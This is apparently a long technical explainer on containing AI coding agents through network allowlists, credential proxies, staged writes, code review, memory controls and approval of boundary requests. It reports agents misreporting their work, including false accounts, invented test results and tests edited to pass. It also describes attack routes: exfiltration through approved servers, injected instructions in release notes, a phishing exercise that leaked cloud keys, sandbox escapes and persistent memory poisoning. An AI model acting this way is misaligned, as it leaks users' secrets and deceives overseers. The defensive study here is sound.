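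A permitted server can also pass data on to one that isn't permitted. Ghosh gives the example of the Go module proxy, a public server that fetches packages for the Go programming language from wherever they are hosted. If an agent asks it for a package that an attacker hosts, details of the request can reach the attacker, even though the sandbox contacted only the approved server. A downloads-only rule doesn't prevent this, because the request is an ordinary download. Tracekit Box puts the Go servers in a separate preset, so operators take on this risk only if they select that preset. OpenAI's preset included another Go module proxy, `goproxy.io`, in the general list.

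Certificates can also turn a server into a relay. Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026) reports that the security start-up AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a product for running code in isolation. The flaw let an agent use a specially made certificate to make an approved server contact an attacker's server and pass data to it. When the report appeared on October 13, Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to work out a fix. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out.

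So an operator who adds a server to the list has to consider what data the server accepts, who can read that data afterwards, and whether the server makes requests for its users. This is feasible for three servers, but it is a lot to ask of a developer who selects a preset with dozens of domains.

### Narrower permissions

The fix for Cowork kept the approved address but allowed only some requests to it. Anthropic restricts access to GitHub in a similar way. In the cloud sessions it hosts, all GitHub operations go through a dedicated proxy, which accepts API requests only for repositories attached to the session. The agent in the dependency job can therefore open a pull request in its own repository but can't use the API to post the code in someone else's repository.

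This proxy also makes ordinary work slightly harder. It rejects all requests to GraphQL, one of GitHub's two programming interfaces, probably because the repository appears in the body of a GraphQL request rather than the address, which makes such requests harder to filter. GitHub's command-line tool uses GraphQL for common pull request commands, so those commands fail. The proxy's error message directs the agent to the other interface, where it can still open the pull request.

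The restriction doesn't stop hostile text from coming in. Public files on GitHub come from a different address, `raw.githubusercontent.com`, which is on Anthropic's default allowlist. The agent can therefore read a file an attacker has published, even if the GitHub proxy would block anything sent to the attacker's repository.

Someone has to write rules like these separately for each service, with a good understanding of what its functions do. Anthropic could do this for its own API and for GitHub, which nearly every session uses. Nobody is likely to do it for every domain in a large preset, so the practical choice for most destinations is still to allow or block the whole server.

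The new Codex Cloud can join a company's private network through software from Tailscale, so that the agent can use internal services and test systems. Tailscale warns that, by default, Codex could reach nearly everything on that network. OpenAI's integration passes only web traffic and some other connections through a proxy, and it doesn't support remote login over SSH, but Codex could still reach any internal service with a web interface. Tailscale recommends labelling the agent's machines and giving the label access to particular services. Without a label, a machine inherits the access of the employee who created its key, which for a senior engineer could include most of the company's systems.

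### Traffic that bypasses the allowlist

In Claude Code's cloud sessions, some traffic doesn't go through the allowlist. GitHub operations use their own proxy. Connectors, which let the agent use outside services such as a company's chat or document system, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers, so a session can use a connector whose address isn't on the list. Anthropic advises users to turn off any connector they don't need.

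Keys that users store for the agent can also widen its network access, though this is less obvious. When a user adds a key for a particular service, such as a testing service, sessions in that environment can generally contact the service even if the network setting would otherwise block it. To find out where a session can send data, an administrator therefore has to check the connectors and stored keys as well as the allowlist.

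Programs on a developer's computer can also communicate with each other through *Unix sockets*, without using the network. Some of these programs have far more power than the agent. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's control socket would in effect give the agent access to the whole host, because the agent could have Docker start a container with the host's files inside. Codex's network filter blocks Unix sockets until the user allows particular ones.

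## Letting an agent use credentials it cannot read

Developers usually supply a GitHub token, such as the one the dependency job needs, in an environment variable or a file, where any command on the machine can read it. The token is normally a bearer credential, which works for whoever presents it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent holding such a credential can both use it and reveal it.

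A credential proxy lets an agent use a key without having a copy that it could leak. The real key stays on a machine or in a process that the agent can't reach, and the proxy adds it to the agent's requests after they leave the sandbox.

### The February 2026 exercise

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, described earlier, the agent could read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their login keys, and it sent the contents to an outside address in 24 of 25 tries. Because the request came through the user, the model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect.

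Anthropic argues that a human contractor would have done the same with this script. That may be too generous to the model, since a careful contractor might ask why a setup step sends keys to a stranger. But a company can't rely on every contractor to be careful.

The environmental limit that could have stopped the theft depends on where the agent runs. Claude Code's local sandbox lets commands read files outside the project, so a network rule would have had to block the upload. A cloud session starts from a fresh copy of the repository, so it wouldn't have contained the key file. But a user can undo this protection by putting a cloud key in the session's environment variables, which every command can read.

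The prompt was still dangerous after the exercise. Researchers shared it on the company's internal Slack, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Claude Code's git proxy

When our developer connects a GitHub account to Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the real token encrypted on its own servers. The agent then pushes its branch in three steps:

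1. Git, the version-control program on the virtual machine, contacts Anthropic's GitHub proxy with a limited credential for that session.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and checks what the push would do.
3. If the push passes, the proxy replaces the limited credential with the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

The second step now checks less than it did when Anthropic launched the service in October 2025. At that time, the proxy allowed pushes only to the branch configured for the session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Cloud environments*, the proxy still rejects branch deletions and tags (labels for particular versions), but it no longer limits which branches a push can update. A team that wants that limit must set it on GitHub with branch protection rules or rulesets. Without it, our agent could push directly to the project's main branch if the developer's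 account can.

Access to GitHub's API works similarly. Inside the session, the variable `GITHUB_TOKEN` contains only the text `proxy-injected`, and the proxy substitutes the real credential in outgoing requests. If the developer sets `GITHUB_TOKEN` to a real token, the session receives it unchanged and the agent can read it.

Anthropic has since extended the method to other services. It previously told users in its documentation that cloud environments had no secrets store and that they shouldn't add keys. Users can now store a "network secret" with the hosts it is for, and a proxy attaches it to requests to those hosts.

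### GitHub's separate containers

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents in automated jobs on GitHub Actions. By default, everything in an Actions job shares one virtual machine, and every process can see the keys in environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood* warns that a hijacked agent could search these places and the job's logs for keys, then publish them in an issue or a comment.

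GitHub therefore gives the agent its own container and puts the keys in others. One of these, the API proxy, holds the key for the model provider. The agent sends it requests without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them. Another container, the MCP gateway, starts the agent's tool servers and holds the keys they need. To read an issue, the agent sends a request to the gateway, which passes it to a GitHub tool server that has a token.

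The API proxy doesn't identify which program in the agent's container is calling it, and GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns operators not to rely on it to do so. In the dependency job, a malicious package could use the company's model account while the tests run, but it couldn't copy the key and keep using the account after the job ended.

### Placeholders in Tracekit Box

In Tracekit Box, the operator ties each key to exact host names and to one header, a labelled field in a web request. For our job, the operator could tie the GitHub token to `api.github.com` and the `Authorization` header. The agent sees only a placeholder, `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 characters. When a program sends the placeholder in the right header to the right host, the proxy on the host computer swaps in the real token and records the use.

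The proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read. It also searches responses for the real token in several common encodings and removes it, in case a server repeats it to the agent. The placeholder can still leave over encrypted connections that the proxy doesn't decrypt, but it is useless to whoever receives it.

In Ghosh's tests, a test server received the real value in the correct header, and the proxy refused a request that carried the placeholder in a different header. Automated tests with malformed input then exposed a serious flaw. The proxy could misread the destination of one kind of request, so it might have sent a real key to another site while logging the approved one. Such a bug is worse in a credential proxy than in an ordinary one because the misdirected request carries a working key. Ghosh fixed the flaw, but no capable agent has yet tried to defeat the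 system.

Ghosh's product comparison lists agent sandboxes such as E2B as lacking this protection, but E2B's documentation describes a proxy outside the sandbox that adds stored keys to encrypted requests. The method is therefore less unusual than the comparison suggests.

### What secrecy costs

GitHub writes that agents with no secrets "require a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the rest of the project's setup. GitHub lets the agent read the virtual machine's file system, because rebuilding the setup inside the agent's container would have duplicated existing code and opened the firewall to more destinations. To hide keys, it covers selected folders with empty ones. The tools keep working, but the keys stay secret only if GitHub has covered every folder that contains one.

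Some programs also need the real key. In a Claude Code session, a script that reads `GITHUB_TOKEN` gets an unusable placeholder. Anthropic's proxy never attaches network secrets to requests to the main public package servers, so a project that needs to log in to one of them for private packages must authenticate another way.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report a related problem from tests of a credential vault made by their own company, Corvic. The vault passed all 16 security checks. In one, a request to GitHub succeeded although the sandbox contained no GitHub key. But the agent couldn't use an economic data service, because the vault put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address. Nothing leaked when that request failed. The 16 checks are a small sample, and they didn't include redirects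 or an approved server under an attacker's control.

### The confused deputy

Even if the agent never sees the key, it can still misuse the authority the key gives it. This is a case of the *confused deputy* problem, which the software architect Norm Hardy described in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. His example is a compiler at the company Tymshare. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Tymshare allowed the compiler to write to a system folder so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

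The user did not have permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler's authority came from both the company and the user, and it could not specify which authority to use for a particular write.

An agent with a credential proxy acts with the developer's authority, but it takes in text from the package's release notes and any error messages as well as from the developer. If text in the release notes leads it to push a harmful change, the proxy receives a valid session credential and an ordinary push, with nothing to show that a stranger suggested the change.

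Docker's *Credentials* describes another arrangement with this limit, in which a sandbox can forward requests to a program on the developer's computer that holds login and signing keys. Code in the sandbox can't copy a key, but it can request signatures. Malicious code could therefore get the developer's signature on its own changes for as long as the connection is available.

Other systems can also mistake the agent's actions for the user's. Claude Code can watch a pull request and answer reviewers' comments from the user's GitHub account. In some repositories, a comment can start a program that deploys infrastructure, and Anthropic warns that the agent's replies may trigger it. Anthropic labels the replies as the agent's work, but the label won't prevent this if the program checks only which account posted them.

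The risk grows when agents delegate work to each other. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent allowed to summarise invoices. The agent reads a message requesting a payment and forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on its own read-only limit. The payment service then receives a valid credential, but nothing showing that the original user allowed only reading.

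Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that identifies something and grants permission to use it. The company would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would have supplied one for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file couldn't have supplied a capability for it.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that delegate. Each agent receives a grant that lists its purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may use. An agent can narrow the grant when it delegates a task but cannot widen it, and software outside the model checks every action. In 45 test cases with hostile text, one model proposed the attacker's action 42 times and another 44 times, and the software blocked every one of these actions.

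In a separate set of 90 longer runs, the system cut the leakage rate from 84% to 20%. The researchers also prove that a system of this kind can't prevent leaks to a permitted destination that the attacker can observe unless it examines what the agent sends or how much. If our dependency job were in a public repository, the pull request would be such a destination.

### How much harm each token allows

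A proxy that hides a token doesn't by itself reduce what the token permits, so an agent can still write through a hidden token that has write access. Kenney and colleagues scored several risks out of 25 before and after adding a vault. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the reasoning behind them is sound.

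Suppose hostile text takes over the agent in the dependency job, and the proxy hides the token but allows everything the token permits. The possible harm then depends on the token's scope:

| Scope | What the agent could read | What the agent could change |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's whole account | Every private repository the developer can open | Every repository the developer can write to |
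| One repository | That repository | Any unprotected branch in it, possibly including the main one |
| One branch | The whole repository | Only the branch with the upgrade |

GitHub (2022) describes its older "classic" personal tokens as reaching every repository and organisation that the user can access. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a developer can limit the newer fine-grained tokens to selected repositories and specific permissions, although they don't yet support everything the classic ones do. For our job, limiting the token to one repository instead of the whole account probably brings the largest gain, because it protects the company's other projects.

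Limiting an agent's write access to one branch instead of the whole repository protects the main code from direct changes. GitHub's tokens don't offer this limit, so a proxy or repository rules must enforce it. The limit doesn't keep the project secret, because the agent still needs to read it.

An agent that can push to only one branch can still do damage, because a push can start automated workflows that may have access to stronger tokens and other secrets. By default, GitHub treats its own Copilot agent like an outside contributor, so the workflows wait until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announces a setting that removes the wait for teams that want test results sooner. With that setting on, an agent confined to one branch could write code that runs with credentials the agent never had.

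A proxy can also restrict an agent more tightly than its token does. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the starting policy lets an agent read from GitHub's API but not write to it. Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions* describes a similar rule for its coding agent, which gets the user's permissions or those of Mistral's GitHub app, whichever are narrower. A narrow token is still safer, since a thief who stole a broad one from the proxy could use it without the proxy's limits.

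### Expiry and revocation

Classic GitHub tokens need not expire, so a stolen one may still work long after the agent has finished. Creddy, a small third-party tool, gives Claude Code a token that covers only chosen repositories and expires after an hour. But it puts the token in the agent's environment, where the agent can read it. An hour is plenty of time for an attacker's program to copy a private repository, so a short lifetime is a poor substitute for keeping the token out of the sandbox.

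An agent can use a token that is separate from the user's own credentials. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) explains that, since June 2026, GitHub Agentic Workflows can use the token built into GitHub Actions, so teams no longer have to create and store a long-lived personal token. If a Claude Cowork session goes wrong, someone can revoke its limited token without cancelling the user's own credentials.

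Proxies also make it easier to replace a key. E2B's proxy looks up the current value for every request, so a new key takes effect without a change to the sandbox. But someone still has to remove keys that are no longer needed. Anthropic's network secrets apply to every session in an environment until a user deletes them, and archiving the environment doesn't remove them from sessions that are still running.

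When an agent delegates authority, revocation has to reach every agent that received authority from it. Otherwise, a helper agent that is waiting in a queue when the user cancels the job could start work later with a token that is still valid. In DelegateGuard, revoking one grant also revokes every grant that came from it. There is still little research on such mechanisms. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on identity and credential delegation.

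Revocation stops future requests, but it can't undo a push that GitHub has already accepted or make an outsider forget the code in it.

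## Holding back lasting changes until they are checked

An operator can avoid undoing a push by letting the agent propose lasting changes instead of making them. Software outside the sandbox holds each proposal, called a *staged write*, and carries it out only if it passes a check. Checking every command this way would bring back approval fatigue, so the operator first has to work out which effects need checking.

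### Effects that nobody can undo

The database researcher Jim Gray (1981) studied transactions, which are groups of actions that must either all take effect or all fail. Gray sorted the actions by what has to happen when a transaction fails. The system can ignore some of them, such as changes to temporary files, and must reverse others. The rest, which Gray called "real" actions, are irreversible. The same sorting works for the dependency job:

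| Effect | Examples | If the developer rejects the work |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears with the sandbox | Installed packages, test databases, failed attempts at a fix | The provider deletes the machine |
| Reversible | A new branch or pull request in the private repository | Someone deletes the branch or closes the pull request |
| Irreversible | A sent email, source code posted in public | Someone can only limit the damage, for example by sending a correction |

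Many effects are only partly reversible. Closing an unwanted pull request doesn't recall the notifications colleagues have already received, or undo an automated workflow that has already run. Reading can be irreversible too. As Zhong and colleagues point out, nobody can make an agent unread a leaked key, so staging the agent's writes doesn't protect secrets.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, explains that an agent often can't literally undo its effects on outside systems because it doesn't own those systems. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll changes back. Researchers therefore seem to have paid little attention to recovery, though many of the other works probably didn't need rollback.

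### The output commit problem

Engineers who build fault-tolerant systems have dealt with irreversible effects for decades. A long-running program can save copies of its state, called checkpoints. If it crashes, it returns to the last one and repeats the lost work. This works only if everything the program has affected can be rolled back too. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* describes the outside world as the input and output devices that can't be rolled back. A cash machine, for example, can't take back the notes it has handed out. The system must therefore make sure, before releasing any output, that the program will never have to return to a point before that output, which is known as the *output commit problem*.

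A developer may want to undo an agent's work even when the agent hasn't crashed, because the work isn't what the developer wanted. A fault-tolerant system can release output as soon as it has saved enough information to rebuild the program's state, but rebuilding an agent's state wouldn't correct a bad email it had already sent. An irreversible effect, such as sending an email, has to wait until a person or a program accepts the work behind it.

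While the effect is on hold, the agent can't see its result. This matters little in the dependency job, where the pull request is the last step. But some companies run their full test suite only after a push to GitHub. If the push is on hold, the agent can't find out which tests fail and fix the problems.

### One-way isolation

Security researchers applied the same idea to untrusted programs long before coding agents existed. *One-way Isolation* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which a program can read the user's real files but can't change them. When the program tries to write to a file, the system makes a private copy and sends the write there. Later reads go to the same copy, so the program behaves as if its changes were real. The user then inspects the changes and either discards them or *commits* them, which applies them to the real files. Programs typically ran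 less than 10% slower in this system. An earlier tool (Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar, 2003) needed no administrator rights, but it could more than double a program's running time and had no systematic way to commit changes.

Committing is difficult because the real files may have changed since the program started. Sun and colleagues wanted the result to look as if the program had done all its work at the moment of the commit. Their system therefore commits automatically only if no file the program read has been changed from outside since the program first read it.

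Databases often use a looser rule, *serialisability*, which accepts any result that could have come from running the two sets of changes one after the other. Suppose the program edits a file while the user deletes the original. The program's edit could have come first and the user's deletion second, so the looser rule allows the commit, and the file that the user has just inspected disappears. Under the stricter rule, the system reports a conflict, and the user can discard the work, run the program again or merge the changes by hand. Our developer would face a similar choice if a colleague edited the list of dependencies while the agent was working.

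The design also covered network traffic. Programs were to send changes to outside services only through a proxy, which would hold each change until the commit and respond to the program's later queries as if the change had already happened. Sun and colleagues built such a proxy only for files and left email and the web for later. They aimed to protect the computer from damage, not to keep its data secret.

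In 2024, Patil and colleagues applied these ideas to language models with GoEx, a system that lets a person judge an action after seeing its result. To make this safe, GoEx relies on undoing the action where possible and otherwise on limiting the damage it could do.

### File systems that can go back

Several systems from 2026 let agents try changes to files and keep or discard them. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, which lets an agent try several solutions at once, each in its own branch with a separate view of the files. The first attempt to succeed commits its changes, and the system cancels the others because they started from files that are now out of date. In the dependency job, one attempt could install the newest version of the package while another tries an older one. Creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds, whatever the size of the project.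 But BranchFS covers only files, and a companion proposal covers running programs. If a losing attempt has sent a request over the network, discarding its branch doesn't take the request back.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS for agents that work directly on a user's computer. YoloFS holds every file change until the user commits it, and the agent can't commit its own changes. After each command, it saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. If a build unexpectedly changes the user's login settings, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try something else.

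Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, but YoloFS still held the changes so that the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and asked the user fewer questions.

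Git records changes and can reverse them, but it doesn't track files outside the repository or files excluded by the project's ignore rules, which often include the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Claude Code saves its own snapshots of files it edits, but Wang and Zheng note that these snapshots miss changes made by shell commands, such as installing a package.

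### Holding emails and other outside effects

Other systems apply the same approach to effects beyond the file system. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the agent make the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, possibly for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email. Before making anything final, Atomix also waits until no earlier job can change anything the current job relied on. Otherwise, two agents working on the same trip could each act on out-of-date information.

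In a test, Atomix sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that shouldn't have. Mohammadi and colleagues also ran simulated retail tasks with the older model GPT-4.1 and made 30% of tool calls fail. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks with no leftover errors, compared with 0% to 7% for six other recovery methods. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work did about as well, at 53%, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

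These results assume that an engineer has labelled every tool correctly. If someone labels an email tool as reversible, Atomix sends the message immediately. The results also assume that every outside effect goes through a labelled tool, but an agent with a shell could write a script that contacts a mail server directly. The sandbox's network restrictions can block this. Even then, Atomix can't ensure that two irreversible effects either both happen or both don't. If the first of two emails goes out and the second fails, the job is left half done.

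Checking one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a service failure. The agent reads logs that happen to contain an API key, summarises them and drafts a Slack message to the team. Each step is normal, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon records the sources of each result, so it can trace the message back to the logs even if the summary no longer contains the key's exact text. It commits the job only if the whole chain satisfies its rules, all outside effects are still on hold and it can still reverse the local changes.

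Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. It stopped the harmful effect in all of them, while their adaptations of existing defences stopped it in 14. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the researchers chose the workflows and built the adaptations themselves. Still, the Slack example shows why checking the whole job can help. Tasks also took about a quarter less time with Cordon, not counting the time spent waiting for approvals, which is likely to be the main delay for a user.

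### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub already uses staging in a product. Agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run in containers without secrets, can read from GitHub but can't write to it. If the agent in the dependency job worked this way, its pull request would go through five steps:

1. **Buffer.** The agent calls a tool that checks the format of the request and saves it to a file. The tool has no access to GitHub's programming interface.
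2. **Limit the type.** After the agent stops, other software compares the request with the operations that the workflow's author has allowed.
3. **Limit the number.** The author might allow at most three pull requests per run, for example.
4. **Clean.** The software removes secrets and other unwanted content, such as links to unapproved sites.
5. **Apply.** A separate job opens the pull request, using a credential that the agent never had.

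Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the job that applies the changes should have only the permissions its operations need, so a job that creates issues can't change code. The agent can't choose which existing issue or pull request to change unless the workflow's author allows any target. The author can also run the workflow in a preview mode that shows the changes without making them.

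The specification also partly addresses the problem that the agent can't see the result of a held effect. If the agent wants to create an issue and then refer to it elsewhere, it doesn't yet know the issue's number, so it uses a temporary identifier, which the later job replaces with the real number.

In effect, GitHub gives the agent a general-purpose computer but lets it send out its work only through a narrow interface. This works because the agent needs far fewer kinds of operation to return its work than to do it. For the dependency job, the author could allow only one pull request. A hijacked agent then couldn't flood the repository with comments or write to another project.

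The agent could still open one pull request with harmful code. The filters count operations and look for known patterns in the text, but they can't determine whether the upgrade is a good idea. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may produce content that looks legitimate but is inappropriate, and recommends monitoring and regular review. A permitted pull request can also contain private data.

### Tracekit Box's patch approval

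Tracekit Box stages changes to files. When a job ends, it compares the project folder with the original and produces a *patch*, a list of the differences. Changes elsewhere on the virtual machine disappear. The signer, the program that makes and records Tracekit Box's decisions, must allow every file in the patch before a command on the host computer can apply it to the developer's copy of the project.

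Much of the work goes into ensuring that the signer approves exactly what ends up on disk. Tracekit Box reads the patch with its own strict parser and refuses it if git would read it differently. During testing, Ghosh found a case in which git would have read part of a patch as an ordinary file name, while the parser read it as marking a file's creation or deletion. Tracekit Box also computes the new contents in a temporary location with the user's git settings turned off, because those settings can make git run other programs. Just before writing, it checks that the developer's files haven't changed since the decision.

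Some files need the operator's explicit consent because they affect what happens later:

| Kind of file | Examples | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | GitHub and GitLab workflows, scripts that run before a commit | Run commands on a server or a colleague's computer |
| Git settings | `.gitignore`, `.gitattributes`, `.gitmodules` | Change which files git tracks and how it handles them |
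| Settings for the next session | `tkbox.yaml`, `.envrc`, editor tasks | Loosen the next sandbox or run commands when someone opens the project |
| Credentials | `.npmrc`, `.netrc`, key files | Replace a login or redirect a tool to another server |

Tracekit Box's ready-made action for GitHub never gives this consent, so an unattended job can't change these files.

A list like this can't include every file that matters. To upgrade a package in a JavaScript project, the agent has to edit `package.json`, which can also contain commands that run during installation. That file isn't on the list, and adding it would require consent for every upgrade. The signer also applies a set of rules, so a patch can pass without anyone reading the code.

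The approval covers the whole patch, but writing the changes to the files can fail partway. Tracekit Box then lists the files it has already changed and leaves the developer to repair the project. Sun and colleagues have a stricter idea of a commit, in which all the changes appear to happen at once. This would avoid the problem, but it is harder to achieve with ordinary files.

### How returned work gets past the sandbox

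The sandbox restricts the agent's code only while it is inside. After our developer merges the pull request, the code runs on colleagues' laptops, on test servers and eventually in the company's product, often with access to real credentials. A flaw in the code or a changed build setting or configuration file can then cause the damage that the sandbox prevented during the session. In July 2026, security researchers reported that four popular coding agents could write files inside their sandboxes that trusted programs outside would later run, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

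This can happen before anyone has reviewed the work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review a pull request and started Claude Code, which loaded the project's settings and ran a command that an attacker had put in them. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading the settings. Reading a change on GitHub's website avoids this risk because nothing in the project runs on the reviewer's computer.

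Ghosh's example workflow limits what the agent's code can do between the end of the session and the merge. It splits the work into three jobs. One runs the agent in a sandbox, and another tests the agent's changes without access to any secrets. The final job has the token for writing to GitHub but doesn't run any code from the repository. A malicious test therefore can't steal the token, but this protection ends when someone merges the change.

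### How well review catches bad changes

There is little public evidence on how well reviewers catch bad changes written by agents. The most useful figures come from OpenAI, which trained a version of Codex to review code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.

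So the reviewer often finds something worth fixing. The figures don't show how many bad changes it misses, because nobody knows how many there were. OpenAI also chose to let it miss some problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers stop using a tool that interrupts them too often. That makes sense for everyday bugs, but less sense when the reviewer is the last check on a hijacked agent.

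Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on known bugs, and it found a large share of the serious ones even with little computing time. When they reduced that time, its performance fell faster on code written by models than on code written by people. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it left out any that everyone missed. It also didn't measure how well the reviewer finds deliberately hidden attacks. The same underlying model both wrote and reviewed code, so the writer and reviewer may share blind spots. OpenAI said it was watching for this and had seen no clear sign of it. Today's models are probably better reviewers, but they also write more code for people to check.

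The reviewer found more serious problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. This matters for a dependency upgrade, where the pull request may contain only a new version number and a checksum, and someone can approve it without reviewing the thousands of lines of new code that arrive with the package.

The agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. Some reports in Zhong and colleagues' study described how the agent reacted to the damage it had done. In 68% of these, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account, in one case inventing test results. Something had already gone wrong in all these cases, so agents are surely more reliable in ordinary sessions. In three of the study's reports, the agent had changed the tests to make them pass without fixing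 the code. Our developer should therefore look first at any changes to the tests, since a passing result means little if the agent has altered what the tests check.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee. OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day in October 2025, so even a low miss rate would let many problems through.

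### Memory that outlasts the session

Some of what a cloud agent writes can affect later sessions, even though the provider deletes the agent's machine. Anthropic lists product memory, project instructions, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents. If an attacker's instruction gets into any of these, the agent loads it every time it starts. Anthropic calls this *persistent memory poisoning* and expects the risk to grow as agents keep more information between sessions, but gives no figures on how often it happens.

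Suppose the new package's release notes lead our agent to add a sentence to `CLAUDE.md`, the project instructions file that Claude Code reads when it starts. The sentence tells future agents to skip a security check. A reviewer looking for bugs in the code may think it is harmless. After the merge, the agents of everyone who works on the project will read it. None of the controls described above would stop this, because the sentence is a staged write that passed its check.

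At least the reviewer can see that file in the pull request. Memory that the product stores elsewhere doesn't appear there, so a team could check the pull request carefully and still miss a poisoned note. The team could reasonably hold memory changes the way it holds code changes, although people would probably tire of approving notes even faster than they tire of approving commands.

GitHub separates the memory of its automated workflows by how much it trusts each run. Each of the four trust levels (merged, approved, unapproved and none) has its own branch in the memory store, and only runs at that level can write to it. This is meant to stop a less trusted run from leaving a note that a more trusted run later relies on. GitHub also labels the memory with a code calculated from the team's trust rules, such as its lists of trusted and blocked users, so it can detect when the rules change.

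This separation depends on giving each run the right trust level. If a trusted run reads hostile text and saves a summary of it, the poisoned summary goes into trusted memory. Anthropic expects agents will increasingly need a classifier, a model that looks for suspicious content, to check their saved context at the start of each session. Such a check would miss some attacks, as other model-based checks do.

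Deleting a poisoned note also leaves its earlier effects in place. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking each outside effect to the records that led to it. If our developer later found the sentence in `CLAUDE.md`, the team could use these links to find the agents' pull requests affected by it and review them again.

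## Deciding on requests to go outside the sandbox

A sandbox boundary loose enough for the job that needs the most access gives every other job access it doesn't need, so many products start with a strict boundary and let the agent ask for exceptions. A person, a fixed rule, an administrator's policy or a second model then decides whether to grant each *boundary request*.

### One request from refusal to decision

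Suppose our developer runs the dependency job with Codex on a laptop, where commands have no network access by default. The agent changes the version number and starts the package manager, and the sandbox blocks the download. The agent then asks to run the command with wider permissions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes what happens next if the developer has handed approvals to a second model:

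1. Codex sends the request to a reviewer, a separate agent that only decides whether this action should run.
2. The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning.
3. If the reviewer approves, the command runs. If it refuses, Codex passes on the reason and tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a substantially safer way or stop and ask the developer.
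4. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the agent's turn.

In this job, it might be safer to install a copy of the package already on the laptop. The developer can also overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal.

### People and fixed rules

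A person may know things that aren't in the session's record, such as a colleague's plan to release the project that afternoon. But approval fatigue weakens this advantage. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully for danger. Still, it is a reason to ask for approval of the whole job instead of each action. Devin, another coding agent, does this with one checkpoint for the plan and another for the pull request, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

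The way a request is presented can also mislead the reviewer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the model writes the description, so a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation. It recommends showing the harness's own reason for concern first, and offering one-tap approval only when the harness hasn't flagged the request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests capping each reviewer's workload and planting known-bad requests to measure how many the reviewer catches.

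Fixed rules can decide requests without relying on a human reviewer, who may get tired. OpenAI (2026) has a rule that lets its staff's agents run specific read-only commands outside the sandbox to view pull requests without asking. Broad rules written to save time are riskier. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules covered every command that starts with `python` or `node`, which lets the agent run almost any program.

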